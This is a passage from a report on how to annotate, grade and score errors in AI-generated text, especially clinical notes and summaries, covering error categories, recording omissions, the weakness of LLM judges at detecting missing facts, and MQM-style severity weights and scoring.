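| The fall occurred in the drug group | "The drug cut pain" | Distortion |
| Two patients stopped because of nausea | None | Omission |
| None | "Doctors there now recommend it" | Addition |

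This gives five errors. The least obvious is "the drug cut pain". The source reports only that pain fell among people in the drug group, and the pain might have fallen without the drug. An annotator who thinks readers always read trial results as causal claims might accept this wording and record four errors.

The sentence about nausea contains more than one unit, because it gives both the fact that two patients stopped and the reason. The summary leaves out the whole sentence, so the table counts one omission. If the summary had included only "two patients stopped", the missing reason would itself count as an omission.

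Dividing or pairing the texts differently would change the total. An annotator who doesn't pair 30% with 50% would record an omission and an addition instead of the distortion, for a total of six. An annotator who treats the whole sentence about pain as one unit would record one distortion instead of two, for a total of four. If the specification required only the main result, neither omission would be an error and the total would be three. So two hospitals can't compare error counts unless they use the same specification and the same rules for dividing and pairing the texts.

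### A decision procedure

Annotators need to ask their questions in a set order because several labels can fit the same mistake. *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation* (Lommel, Popović and Burchardt, 2014) gives an example from a project in which professional translators marked errors in machine translations. The English sentence included a remark that began "You're", and the Spanish translation had "Es hija de un cerdo fascista", which would normally mean "She is the daughter of a fascist pig".

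The label depends on how the annotator would correct "Es":

- If the correct word is "Eres", the informal "you are", then "Es" is a *mistranslation*.
- If the correct phrase is "Usted es", the formal "you are", then the translation has an *omission*, because "Usted" is missing.
- If the sentence has an unspoken informal "you" as its subject, then the verb doesn't match it, which is an *agreement* error.

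Two of the three annotators missed the mistake, and the third labelled it an agreement error. Annotators were supposed to choose the first error type on the project's list that applied, unless a more specific type also applied. Mistranslation came before omission on the list, so Lommel and colleagues conclude that mistranslation would be the appropriate label.

The rule makes the labels consistent, but it doesn't show that mistranslation is the better description. If omission had come first in the order, annotators would have counted the same mistake as an omission. Anyone who publishes such counts should therefore publish the order too. The rule also can't help an annotator who sees the phrase as merely awkward and never considers mistranslation.

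Granger and Lefer avoid part of the problem by asking annotators, with a few exceptions, to label the wrong words as they stand, not the correction they have in mind. In the Spanish example, an annotator can ask who the daughter of a fascist pig is. In the English, it is the person being addressed, but a reader of the Spanish will probably think it is someone else. This is therefore a distortion, whichever correction the annotator prefers.

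For AI output, the annotator could ask these questions about each difference and stop at the first that settles it:

1. Does the specification allow the difference? If so, there is no error.
2. Can a reader answer the same specific question from both texts and get different answers? If so, mark a distortion.
3. Can a reader answer a question from the output that the source leaves open? If so, mark an addition.
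4. Can a reader answer a required question from the source that the output leaves open? If so, mark an omission.

Annotators will find it easiest to check the output first for distortions and additions, then the source for omissions. When more than one label fits, they choose the first that applies in the order distortion, addition, omission, so a replaced fact counts as one distortion, not as an omission plus an addition. Distortion comes first because a reader who gets a wrong answer has less reason to check than one who gets no answer, though a team could defend a different order.

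Some passages contain two errors. In the Lyon summary, changing 50% to 30% would still leave the claim that the drug caused the fall, so the annotator should mark both. Granger and Lefer allow two labels on the same words only in this situation, not when an annotator is unsure which label applies. They also tell annotators not to mark a word that would become wrong only after another correction. Suppose a summary names Dr Lee, a man, instead of Dr Patel, a woman, and later calls the doctor "he". The annotator should mark only the name, because "he" is correct for Dr Lee.

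A procedure like this is probably more useful than longer definitions. Lommel and colleagues wrote a decision tree because they found that a list of error types with definitions and general guidelines was not enough for translators, who knew how to fix mistakes but weren't used to classifying them. Silva and colleagues did the same for their Asian-language version of MQM, with separate trees for error type and severity, and a section on tricky cases.

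### Adding a second label

A second label can record the kind of content that each error affects:

- **Entity:** who, what or where, such as a patient, a drug or a city.
- **Number:** an amount, dose or date, including its unit and words such as "about" or "up to".
- **Relation:** how facts connect, such as what caused what, what came first or who said something.
- **Certainty:** whether something is true and how sure anyone is of it, including "not" and "may".
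- **Event:** what happened, such as "performed the operation" instead of "cancelled the operation", or an event that is missing or invented as a whole.

The first four would not be enough, because they don't cover a wrong verb or an invented event. In the Lyon summary, the missing 212 patients are an omitted number, and 50% is a distorted number. "The drug cut pain" distorts a relation. The nausea sentence is an omitted event, and the doctors' recommendation is an added one.

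These labels need rules too. "Up to 27 people" could fall under number or certainty, but the list puts "up to" under number. Units can also cause mistakes even when the figures look right. In one test item from Thellmann and colleagues, a Slovenian translation changed feet to metres and cubic feet to cubic metres, which made the calculation invalid. This error belongs under number because the amount changed. If no label clearly fits, the annotator should leave the second label blank instead of guessing.

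Other schemes besides Zhu and colleagues' already separate the two questions. *Critical error categories and examples* uses phrases such as "critical deletion removing toxic content", describing both how the text changed and what content was affected. Granger and Lefer let annotators add a distortion tag to another error, such as a wrong word, when that error also changes the meaning.

The main advantage of two labels is that people can count the same errors in different ways. A hospital could count every error involving a number, whether the model changed, invented or omitted it, while the developer could compare omissions with additions. The annotator also has only eight definitions to learn, three for the classes and five for the kinds of content, whereas a single list of every combination would need fifteen.

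Single lists also tend to mix the two questions, so their types overlap. Ramnath and colleagues criticise an earlier list for having a "contradiction" type, because a summary with a wrong name or a wrong tense also contradicts its source. They also argue that in another list, predicate and circumstance errors both fall under the broader type "entity error". With two labels, an annotator doesn't have to choose between "contradiction" and "wrong name", because they are answers to different questions.

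However, using two labels gives annotators more chances to disagree. If annotators agreed on each label 80% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on both only 64% of the time.

There is also little direct evidence that annotators can apply two labels well. Zhu and colleagues' annotators gave each error a single label, either the part of the sentence that was wrong or a separate "extrinsic" type for anything the conversation didn't mention. One of the researchers later sorted the extrinsic errors by sentence part and marked the remaining entity, predicate and circumstance errors as intrinsic. Their data show that the two-label format is useful for analysis, but not that it is easy to use while annotating.

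The intrinsic or extrinsic label is also hard to apply to wrong links between statements. Zhu and colleagues' definition depends on whether the wrong words appear in the source, and a false "because" can connect two statements that both appear there. Omission, distortion and addition don't have this problem, because an output can leave out a cause, change it or invent one. These errors are common enough to need a label. Wrong links and references made up 24.0% of the faulty sentences in Zhu and colleagues' meeting summaries and 11.3% in their summaries of everyday chats.

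A single list is still quicker to use when a team cares about only a few mistakes, and its labels can be easier to remember. A nurse may find "wrong dose" easier to apply than "distortion" followed by "number". It is probably best to show annotators a short menu of familiar errors and have the software store two labels for each choice. "Wrong dose" would be stored as "distortion" and "number", and "invented symptom" as "addition" and "event". Annotators would use the four questions for any error not on the menu.

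## Recording and detecting omissions

An omission leaves no words in the output for an annotator to mark. If a clinical note omits a penicillin allergy, every sentence in it can still be correct, so annotators need a procedure that starts from the source.

### Where to record an omission

One option is to mark omissions in the source. The annotator highlights "Penicillin gives me a rash" in the transcript and labels it an omission. Developers can then count omissions by content, such as how many involved medicines. But if the patient mentions the allergy three times, annotators need a rule that only one mention counts, or they will record one omission as three errors.

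Another option is to put a placeholder after each translated segment, which annotators mark if something is absent. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) use the word "[MISSING]" for this in *Error Span Annotation*. In one tutorial example, the German for "The dog ran outside" is translated as "The walked outside", and the annotator has to mark "[MISSING]" as a major error. The researchers chose this over marking omissions in the source so that the method would also work for audio and video.

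A placeholder is quick to use, but it records only that a segment lacks something. That may be enough for a sentence, where a colleague can soon see what is missing, but it provides very little information about a 500-word note. The counts are still informative. In a test on English to German translations, the number of missing-content errors in a segment correlated at −0.45 with the annotator's overall score for it. The correlation was −0.52 for major errors and −0.20 for minor ones, so annotators seem to have taken omissions seriously.

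Some studies record only whether a text contains any omissions. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) had physicians report whether AI-drafted notes from their own clinics contained any "accidental omissions". This method counts the notes with omissions but not the omissions in each note, and each physician decides which omissions were accidental.

The most informative option is to list the facts the output should convey and check each one. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) calls these "key facts" and writes each as a short sentence with one piece of information. A summary's completeness is the share of listed key facts it conveys, so a summary that conveys three out of four scores 75%. A second score, conciseness, is the share of the summary's sentences that convey at least one key fact.

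| Method | What people can count | What they can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the source | Missing passages, by content | What share of the required content is missing |
| Mark a placeholder | Segments with something missing | What is missing |
| Answer yes or no for the whole output | Outputs with something missing | How much is missing, or what |
| Check a list of facts | Missing facts, and their share of the required facts | Whether the list itself is complete |

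For AI output, the list is usually worth the extra work because only the list records how many facts a note had to convey. One omission is much worse in a note that had to convey five facts than in one that had to convey fifty.

### Which facts belong on the list

If the task has a written specification, an annotator can use it to list what the output should include from the source before seeing the output. Reading a fluent summary first can make whatever it leaves out seem unimportant. Song and colleagues prefer lists written by people, who know what matters in fields such as medicine and sales, and use a language model to write the list when no such list exists.

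A clinician's own note is a poor source for the list because it can leave out facts that the transcript contains. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who work at Composo, a company that builds AI evaluation tools, examined 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections of practice consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, most often because a fact was missing. The notes averaged 10.7 such differences in one collection and 7.1 in the other. This doesn't show that the clinicians wrote bad notes, because a language model did the checking by a strict standard and the notes in one collection were meant to be terse.

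Clinicians' choices about what to include may be more useful when pooled across many summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch et al., 2026), a Stanford study, trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from a patient's record a clinician would cover in a summary of the stay. For a new patient, the system selects the 100 sentences the model rates most likely to be covered. An LLM judge then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one, and the system reports any that are missing as possible omissions.

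Lin and colleagues compared this trained system with one that used GPT-5-mini to judge the importance of every sentence. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten possible omissions from each system for 25 AI-written summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary from the trained system and 3.32 from the other. Both clinicians confirmed only 2.84 and 0.68 respectively, so they often disagreed about what a summary had to include. The trained system was also about six times cheaper, at $0.03 to $0.13 per summary.

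The study measured how many reported omissions were real, but not how many omissions the system missed, because that would have required clinicians to read about 580 sentences per admission. The clinicians also judged each sentence separately, and might have accepted more omissions if they had had to fit everything into a short summary. A model trained on past summaries can also learn the wrong priorities. If doctors at a hospital rarely mention allergies in their summaries because another form records them, the model will probably treat allergies as unimportant, even for readers who never see that form. A written specification can correct this, so it should take priority over the model's predictions.

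### How common omissions are in AI-written notes

Several research teams have audited AI scribes, which are programs that draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial products at MedStar Health, an American health care organisation. Researchers and junior doctors read out scripts based on 11 real consultations, and the doctors then checked the drafts and found 127 errors in 44 notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

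Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, tested five scribes on 14 simulated consultations, mostly at Oregon Health & Science University. Clinical experts had listed the key elements of each consultation in advance. On average, 76.3% of the errors were omissions, and nine of the 13 errors that could have caused severe harm or death were omissions too. For example, two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

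A third audit, *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), also came from Oregon. Fox and colleagues put omissions at 54% to 86.3% of all errors across the three audits.

These audits all used simulated consultations, and their research teams overlap, so they are not fully independent. The share of errors that are omissions also depends on how people look for errors. Checking a note against a list of key elements will find most missing elements, but it could overlook an invented detail about something that isn't on the list. A high share doesn't mean a product omits a lot, because the share also rises if the product invents less.

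Other evaluations differ on how much more common omissions are than hallucinations. Lin and colleagues cite one in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five hallucinations in 147 AI-written summaries of patients' records. They also cite a study of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, in which 47% of the summaries contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations. Omissions are probably the most common error in AI-written notes, but their frequency varies between products.

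### Can language models see what is missing?

Few hospitals could pay people to check every note, so developers often use LLM judges. These judges have trouble detecting omissions even in a very simple task. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both versions and asked what was missing.

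Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average F1 score, 71.2%, and no model scored above 40.0% on computer code. The researchers also tested three of the models on finding inserted lines. These models scored about 99% on poems and at least 86.2% on code, and their scores for omissions were 56.9% lower on average.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism language models use to relate pieces of text to one another. A model can't attend to a gap the way it attends to an inserted line, because the gap contains no text. When they put a marker wherever they had removed a line, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed the models where to look.

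These models are from early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones, so the scores are out of date. Ordinary file-comparison software could do this task perfectly because the remaining lines are unchanged, but it could not do so for a clinical note, which rewords almost everything.

Fox and colleagues tested that harder case. They built 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a complete note and a copy with one planted error. In 298 pairs the error was an omission, and in the other 202 it was an addition or a change. They built most of the omission pairs in four steps:

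1. A language model read only the transcript and listed the facts that a complete note should include, with a short supporting quotation for each.
2. Three separate model checks looked for unsupported facts, poor judgements of importance, and information that could not have come from the transcript. A list with a serious problem got one revision, and the researchers generally dropped it if the problem remained.
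3. A model corrected the clinician's original note against the list and the transcript. This became the complete note.
4. A model removed one fact, and other models checked the result.

Fox and colleagues tested the model's lists on consultations they had written themselves, along with their own lists of facts. The model recovered 646 of their 650 facts. But its lists were longer, averaging 42.4 required facts against 24.1, so a further step kept only the facts whose absence would make a note deficient. The model had more trouble with real recordings, and 19 of 57 lists failed the checks at first, partly because it had turned garbled speech into confident statements. After several corrections, only four failed.

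The researchers then compared eight judges, all based on the same GPT model. The eight designs covered every combination of three choices:

- The prompt asked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing.
- The judge answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- The researchers asked once, or asked eight times and combined the answers.

The main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below the complete one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guessed would score 0.50. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or a change, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

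Even those figures overstate how well the judges would do in a hospital, which has only one version of each note. When judging one note at a time, the best of the eight designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judges that gave a yes or no answer and also looked for missing content flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but they flagged 32% of the complete notes too.

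The figures depend on the model. The researchers did not let the GPT judges reason before answering. When one judge was allowed to reason at length, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of pairs. A Gemini model did somewhat better on single notes, flagging about 20% of those with omissions and at most 3.6% of the complete ones. But both models were still much better at finding additions and changes than omissions.

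### Checking facts one by one

Fox and colleagues argue that "Is anything missing?" is a poor question because it gives the model nothing specific to look for. A specific question, such as "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?", is much easier to answer. They tested two methods that replace the open question with specific ones.

In the *pipeline*, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another step removes weak facts and grades the rest by importance, and a judge decides whether each remaining fact is in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing. The other method uses a *single prompt*, written by an optimisation program, to have the model list and check the facts in one go. This method needs a large reasoning allowance to work well.

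The table compares both methods with the best of the eight ordinary judges. "Detected" is the share of notes with omissions that a method flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of notes without known omissions that it flagged. The last two columns come from a separate test on 261 notes written by commercial scribes.

| Method | Detected, planted omissions | False alarms | Detected, scribes' own omissions | False alarms |
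|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Checking facts one by one is clearly better than asking an open question, but both methods missed most of the planted omissions. They did better on omissions the researchers graded critical, of which the pipeline found 39.7% and the single prompt found 58.9%.

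The single prompt costs about $0.05 per note and the pipeline about $0.45, but the pipeline identifies the missing fact, while the single prompt gives only a score below 10. A busy doctor can check one identified fact in seconds but would have to reread the whole note to find out why it scored nine.

The results for commercial scribes show why a hospital can't simply adopt the published settings. The single prompt flagged nearly half of the notes that had no known omissions. Some of these alarms may have been correct, because real notes often have omissions that nobody has recorded. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold for the commercial scribes' notes, it detected 32.2% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. They did not reset the pipeline's threshold.

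On average, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with a planted omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact out of about 38 barely changes the percentage. On a smaller set of notes, a threshold based on this percentage detected 7.6% of omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact detected 20.6% with the same false-alarm rate, using the same answers about which facts were present. A completeness score like Song and colleagues' is useful for comparing systems, but it can hide a dangerous gap in a particular note. An annotator should record which facts are missing as well as the percentage.

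A list of required facts is also of little help in finding invented ones. The pipeline scored only 0.66 at distinguishing complete notes from copies with additions or changes, lower than all eight ordinary judges. A hospital that used it would need a separate check for unsupported content.

This study warrants caution because Composo sells evaluation tools and designed the pipeline itself. The pipeline also lists facts much as the researchers did when they built the test, which could give it an advantage. Fox and colleagues respond that a different fact-checking method, with its own prompts, ranked the pairs about as well as the pipeline did. A physician also reviewed ten disagreements between the pipeline and an ordinary judge and sided with the pipeline every time, but this physician was one of the researchers. No independent clinician has checked whether the planted omissions would count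 as failures in practice.

The gap between omissions and other errors is better supported than the pipeline's exact performance. Fu and colleagues found a similar gap outside medicine, and Fox and colleagues cite separate research in which LLM judges were close to chance at assessing the completeness of medical chatbots' answers. The company has released its test notes and prompts, so others can repeat the main comparison.

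### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

In Fox and colleagues' complete clinical notes, 32.0% of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place, which made it hard to remove a fact entirely. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the checks. Most of the rest failed because a trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

In 57 of the pairs used to test the judges, the researchers removed the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere. For example, the examination section might no longer record a finding that the doctor's assessment still mentions. The pipeline missed all 57 omissions, and the single prompt flagged only four.

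It is debatable whether these are omissions. Under the test for pairing source and output, nothing is missing, because a reader can still answer the question from the note. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of the 61 such pairs they built, the surviving statement was under a different heading. A doctor who looks only at the "Allergies" section will miss an allergy that appears only in the treatment plan.

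The specification should settle whether a fact in the wrong section counts as missing. If it requires allergies under a particular heading, a mention elsewhere is not enough. Even then, "misplaced" is a better label than "omission", because the fix is to move or repeat a sentence, not to recover lost information. Biro and colleagues had a category for irrelevant or misplaced text, which made up 25% of one product's errors. A checker could find misplaced facts automatically by looking for each fact in the section where it belongs, as Fox and colleagues suggest but have not tested.

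Leaving out the 57 disputed pairs raises the detection rates on the remaining omissions to about 31% for the pipeline and about 44% for the single prompt.

### Human and machine reviewers

Biro and colleagues expected omissions to be especially hard for clinicians to notice. A doctor can recognise a false statement on the page, but has to remember the consultation to notice what is missing, and may have seen several other patients since.

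In a later experiment, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in which researchers had planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which does not support a large difference, but they caught only about a quarter to a third of each. The comparison with LLM judges is rough because the physicians did not have the source document and were reviewing messages rather than clinical notes. In the other human studies that Fox and colleagues collected, reviewers caught up to 92% of errors, depending on the task and on whether they had the source.

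Human reviewers therefore seem to miss errors of every kind, while LLM judges miss omissions in particular. Adding an ordinary LLM judge to a human review should help catch invented and altered content but will do little to find omissions. A low error count from such a judge is also weak evidence that a note is complete.

A list of facts can help both kinds of reviewer by giving the model specific questions and saving the doctor from having to remember everything the patient said. The model could list the facts that seem to be missing, with the relevant lines of the transcript, and the doctor could decide which belong in the note. Nobody in these studies tested whether doctors catch more omissions this way. Doctors might stop looking for anything the model hadn't listed, which would be risky with a tool like the pipeline, since it did not flag three quarters of the notes with planted omissions.

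## Grading severity and computing a score

Annotators grade an error's severity separately from its type, because errors of the same type can have very different effects. Most punctuation errors don't change the meaning, but "Let's eat, grandma" means something different without its comma. Freitag and colleagues, who use this example, had annotators grade severity independently of the error category. The Geneva framework for legal translation, published by Transius, the University of Geneva's legal translation centre, notes that a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage.

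### Four levels of severity

Lommel and colleagues define four levels by how much an error affects the use of the text. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Definition | Example from a clinical note |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A change the reviewer would merely prefer, or an error that is not the translator's fault | The note repeats a wrong date that the patient gave |
| Minor | The error has a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is | The note omits that the knee pain began on a Tuesday |
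| Major | The error seriously affects the use of the text, for example by changing or losing significant meaning | The note says the patient has finished physiotherapy, but they have just started |
| Critical | The error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm | The note omits a penicillin allergy |

The neutral level is useful for AI output because annotators can record a mistake in the source without counting it against the software. The Geneva framework has no such level.

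Severity also depends on the specifications. *Preliminary Stage*, part of an online MQM tutorial, notes that the same error can be critical in one project and minor or neutral in another. A wrong appointment time may be minor in a summary of old records, but it is at least major in a letter telling the patient when to come.

### How many points each error costs

Each severity level has a multiplier, which is the number of penalty points an error at that level normally adds. MQM's default multipliers are 0, 1, 5 and 25, so one critical error adds as many points as 25 minor ones. Lommel and colleagues recommend steep increases like these because risk also rises steeply with severity.

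Researchers at WMT mostly use the weights that Freitag and colleagues introduced: 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because they expected annotators to disagree about the boundary between major and critical errors. They kept a weight of 25 for passages too garbled to annotate. They averaged the penalty points per segment rather than per word, and a lower score is better.

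Other users of MQM have changed the weights. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) applies the 0.1 penalty to all minor fluency errors, not just punctuation. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) uses 10 for critical errors. The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) uses 50 for minor errors, 150 for major and 1,500 for critical, so a major error counts as much as three minor ones and a critical error as much as 30. MQM scores are therefore comparable only if they are calculated with the same weights.

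None of these weights measures harm directly. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking of systems stable and telling the systems apart. That criterion makes sense for a competition, but it doesn't show that a wrong dose is five times as bad as a missing date.

Lommel and colleagues describe a more practical way of setting weights, used by an organisation whose evaluators had already marked errors in many translations and separately judged whether each was acceptable. The organisation looked for weights that came close to reproducing those judgements, then tested them on new work. A hospital could do the same with notes that its clinicians have accepted or rejected.

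### From errors to a score

The basic MQM score takes three steps:

1. Penalty total = sum of (error count × severity multiplier × type weight)
2. Per-word penalty = penalty total ÷ words evaluated
3. Score = (1 − per-word penalty) × maximum score

The maximum score is usually 100, and the type weight is 1 unless the client considers some types more important. *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), from the same tutorial, gives an example with three error types. Three minor errors of one type add 3 penalty points, two major errors of a type with weight 2 add 20, and seven minor errors of another type add 7. The penalty total is 30, which would give a score of 97 for a 1,000-word text.

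The summary of the Lyon trial scores much worse, partly because its source has only 21 words. Suppose an annotator accepts "the drug cut pain" as normal wording and marks the other four errors.

| Error | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the 212 patients | Minor | 1 |
| Changes 30% to 50% | Major | 5 |
| Omits the patients who stopped because of nausea | Major | 5 |
| Adds that doctors recommend the drug | Major | 5 |
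| **Total** | | **16** |

The per-word penalty is 16 ÷ 21, or about 0.76, so the score is about 24 out of 100. If a second annotator marks the same errors but calls the missing nausea minor, the penalty total falls to 12 and the score rises to about 43. If a third annotator agrees with the first but also marks "the drug cut pain" as a major error, the total is 21 and the score is 0. A single critical error would add 25 points to the penalty total and push the score below zero. *LQM* (2026), an adaptation of MQM, replaces negative scores with 0.

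The score also depends on which words the annotator counts. Lommel and colleagues usually count the words in the source. A translation is normally about as long as its source, but a summary or note can be much shorter. Suppose software turns an 8,000-word consultation into a 400-word note with 40 penalty points. The note scores 99.5 if the hospital divides by the words in the consultation and 90 if it divides by the words in the note. Dividing by the note's length would also reward padding. For clinical notes, it is probably better to report each note's penalty points alongside the number of facts it had to convey.

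### Why short texts give unstable scores

In the Lyon example, a disagreement about the severity of one error changed the score by 19 points. In a 1,000-word text, the same disagreement would change it by only 0.4 points.

The European Parliament reduces this effect by treating any sample shorter than 1,500 characters as if it had 1,500. With its multipliers and equal type weights, the first two annotators would give the Lyon summary 67 and 73. But the scores are closer together only because the formula in effect adds nearly 1,400 characters of error-free text.

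Chance is a further problem when a short sample represents a longer text or a whole system. *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation* (Gladkoff, Han and Gasova, 2025) gives the typical variation in the number of errors as roughly the square root of the expected number. The table applies this to software that averages four minor errors per 1,000 words.

| Words checked | Expected errors | Typical variation |
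|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | ±1 |
| 1,000 | 4 | ±2 |
| 4,000 | 16 | ±4 |

About 37% of the 250-word samples would contain no errors, so the software could easily look perfect. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and evenly spread. Lommel and colleagues point out that neither is true of real texts, where one mistake can cause others, so real samples probably vary more.

This sampling problem doesn't arise if the annotator checks the whole text and wants to judge only that text. The errors in the Lyon summary are certain enough to justify rejecting it, even though its exact score is uncertain. But one bad summary is little evidence about the model that wrote it.

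### Different methods for different lengths

Lommel and colleagues, several of whom belong to the MQM Council, recommend a different method for each of three ranges of sample size. They call this the multi-range theory.

| Sample size | Method |
|---|---|
| Under about 250 words | Statistical quality control |
| About 250 to 5,000 words | Linear scoring, close to the length for which the client set the pass mark |
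| Over about 5,000 words | Non-linear scoring |

These limits are rough. *Preliminary Stage* starts the middle range at 500 words, and Gladkoff and colleagues end it at 3,000. Lommel and colleagues cite earlier research that found low variability only above about 3,400 words, and they consider even a 2,000-word sample significantly uncertain. A score for 300 words may be usable but is imprecise.

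Manufacturers use statistical quality control to decide whether to accept a large batch after inspecting a few items. It estimates the risks of rejecting a good batch and accepting a bad one, instead of giving a quality score. Lommel and colleagues don't work out the details for translation, but the approach should suit clinical notes, which are often short. A hospital could choose 100 notes at random and record whether each passes. If all pass, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of its notes would fail.

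**Linear scoring.** The basic formula is linear, which means that a text twice as long may have twice as many penalty points. Its scores tend to crowd together near 100. In Lommel and colleagues' examples, a client who allows five points per 1,000 words of legal translation has a pass mark of 99.5, while one who allows 28 points in technical help has a pass mark of 97.2. Calibration stretches the scale so that both can use the same pass mark, such as 90:

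Calibrated score = 100 − points per 1,000 words × (100 − pass mark) ÷ points allowed per 1,000 words

A text with four points per 1,000 words would then score 92 as a legal translation and 98.6 as technical help.

**Non-linear scoring.** Linear scoring can be too lenient with long texts. A large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that one major mistranslation might be enough to fail a single page, but that seven in seven pages would be far too many. The buyer wanted to fail the longer text at three or four.

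Gladkoff and colleagues surveyed quality managers at three large institutions about how many minor errors they would accept in texts of one to 20 pages. They asked about the lengths in random order and told the managers not to calculate. At one institution, the answers included five errors in five pages, seven in ten and eight in 20. The researchers fitted a logarithmic curve to such answers:

Points allowed = a × ln(1 + b × words)

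Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the client's tolerance at two lengths determines a and b. If a client allows two points in 250 words and five in 1,000, then a is about 3.688 and b about 0.00288. For 3,000 words, the curve gives a limit of 8.4 points, while scaling the 1,000-word limit linearly would give 15.

The survey supports stricter limits for long texts, but it doesn't establish the exact curve. At the institution just mentioned, managers allowed exactly one error per page for texts of two to five pages, so their answers were linear over that range and flattened only after it. Gladkoff and colleagues acknowledge that they surveyed few institutions and collected opinions instead of running a controlled experiment. They expect the curve to apply to other AI-generated text but have not tested this.

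The curve could also be a poor choice for clinical notes. It is more lenient with short texts than a linear rule based on 1,000 words, allowing two points in 250 words instead of 1.25. Readers may well tolerate an extra error in a short note, but that doesn't make the error less dangerous.

### When one critical error fails a text

Under linear scoring, a long text can pass despite a critical error. If a client allows ten penalty points per 1,000 words, a 5,000-word text can have up to 50, and one critical error adds only 25. Many organisations therefore fail any text with a critical error, whatever its score.

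Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, tested how much difference this rule makes. Three models from 2025 translated 20 passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen. Half came from a theoretical work with two published English translations, and half from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. At least two experts reviewed each of the 60 translations and agreed on the type and severity of every error.

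A translation needed a score of at least 87 to pass. The researchers then applied a stricter rule, under which any translation with a critical error also failed.

| Work | Passed on score alone | Passed with the critical-error rule |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical work | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Drug recipes | 63.3% | 43.3% |

The rule failed nine translations that had passed on score. The passages had about 215 words, so a translation with one critical error and no others would score about 88, just enough to pass. Zainaldin and colleagues chose the pass mark after looking at the scores, and the rule would have changed fewer results if the mark had been higher.

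The average scores also understated the risk. Two passages full of rare drug terms caused most of the critical errors. Without those passages, the recipes averaged 91.4, less than four points below the theoretical work. But only 54.2% of the remaining recipe translations passed under the critical-error rule, compared with 86.7% for the theoretical work.

Zainaldin and colleagues recommend the strict rule for readers who can't check the translation against the Greek. Experts who can spot and correct an isolated error may prefer the score alone. The same distinction applies to AI-drafted notes. A doctor who reads a note months later usually can't check it against the consultation.

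The rule's weakness is that a single grade can decide the result. A hospital that adopts it should define "critical" in writing and have a second person confirm each critical error. It should also compare failure rates only between notes of similar length, because longer notes are more likely to contain a critical error.

### Does a written rubric make grades more consistent?

Fox and colleagues needed severity grades for the facts in their test of omission detection. When two models graded the same 171 items without written instructions, their agreement was not far above chance (kappa 0.177). The models gave the same grade 66% of the time, but one was much harsher. Of the 52 items that the other placed in the middle grade, it graded 37 as critical.

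The researchers then wrote a rubric with three grades, called critical, supporting and peripheral. The grader asks these questions in order:

1. Would the next clinician plausibly do something different because of the error? If so, it is critical.
2. Does the error remove a safeguard or create a later risk, such as a forgotten allergy? If so, it is critical.
3. Does the error materially weaken the note as a record? If so, it is supporting.
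4. Otherwise, it is peripheral.

A grader who can't decide between two grades chooses the lower one.

Two models using this rubric reached a kappa of 0.662, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the rubric. The original pair were successive versions from one model family, while the new pair came from different families and graded 683 items. On the original, harder design, agreement between models using the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56. The rubric probably helped a lot, though less than the headline figures suggest.

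The rubric also made the grades harsher. One model rated 64% of 472 items critical with the rubric, up from 51% without it. A hospital that introduces a rubric should therefore not compare its new count of critical errors with the old one.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians can use the rubric too. An independent clinician graded 12 findings from a related study without seeing the existing grades, and gave nine the same grade and three a neighbouring grade. The sample is too small to show more than rough agreement.

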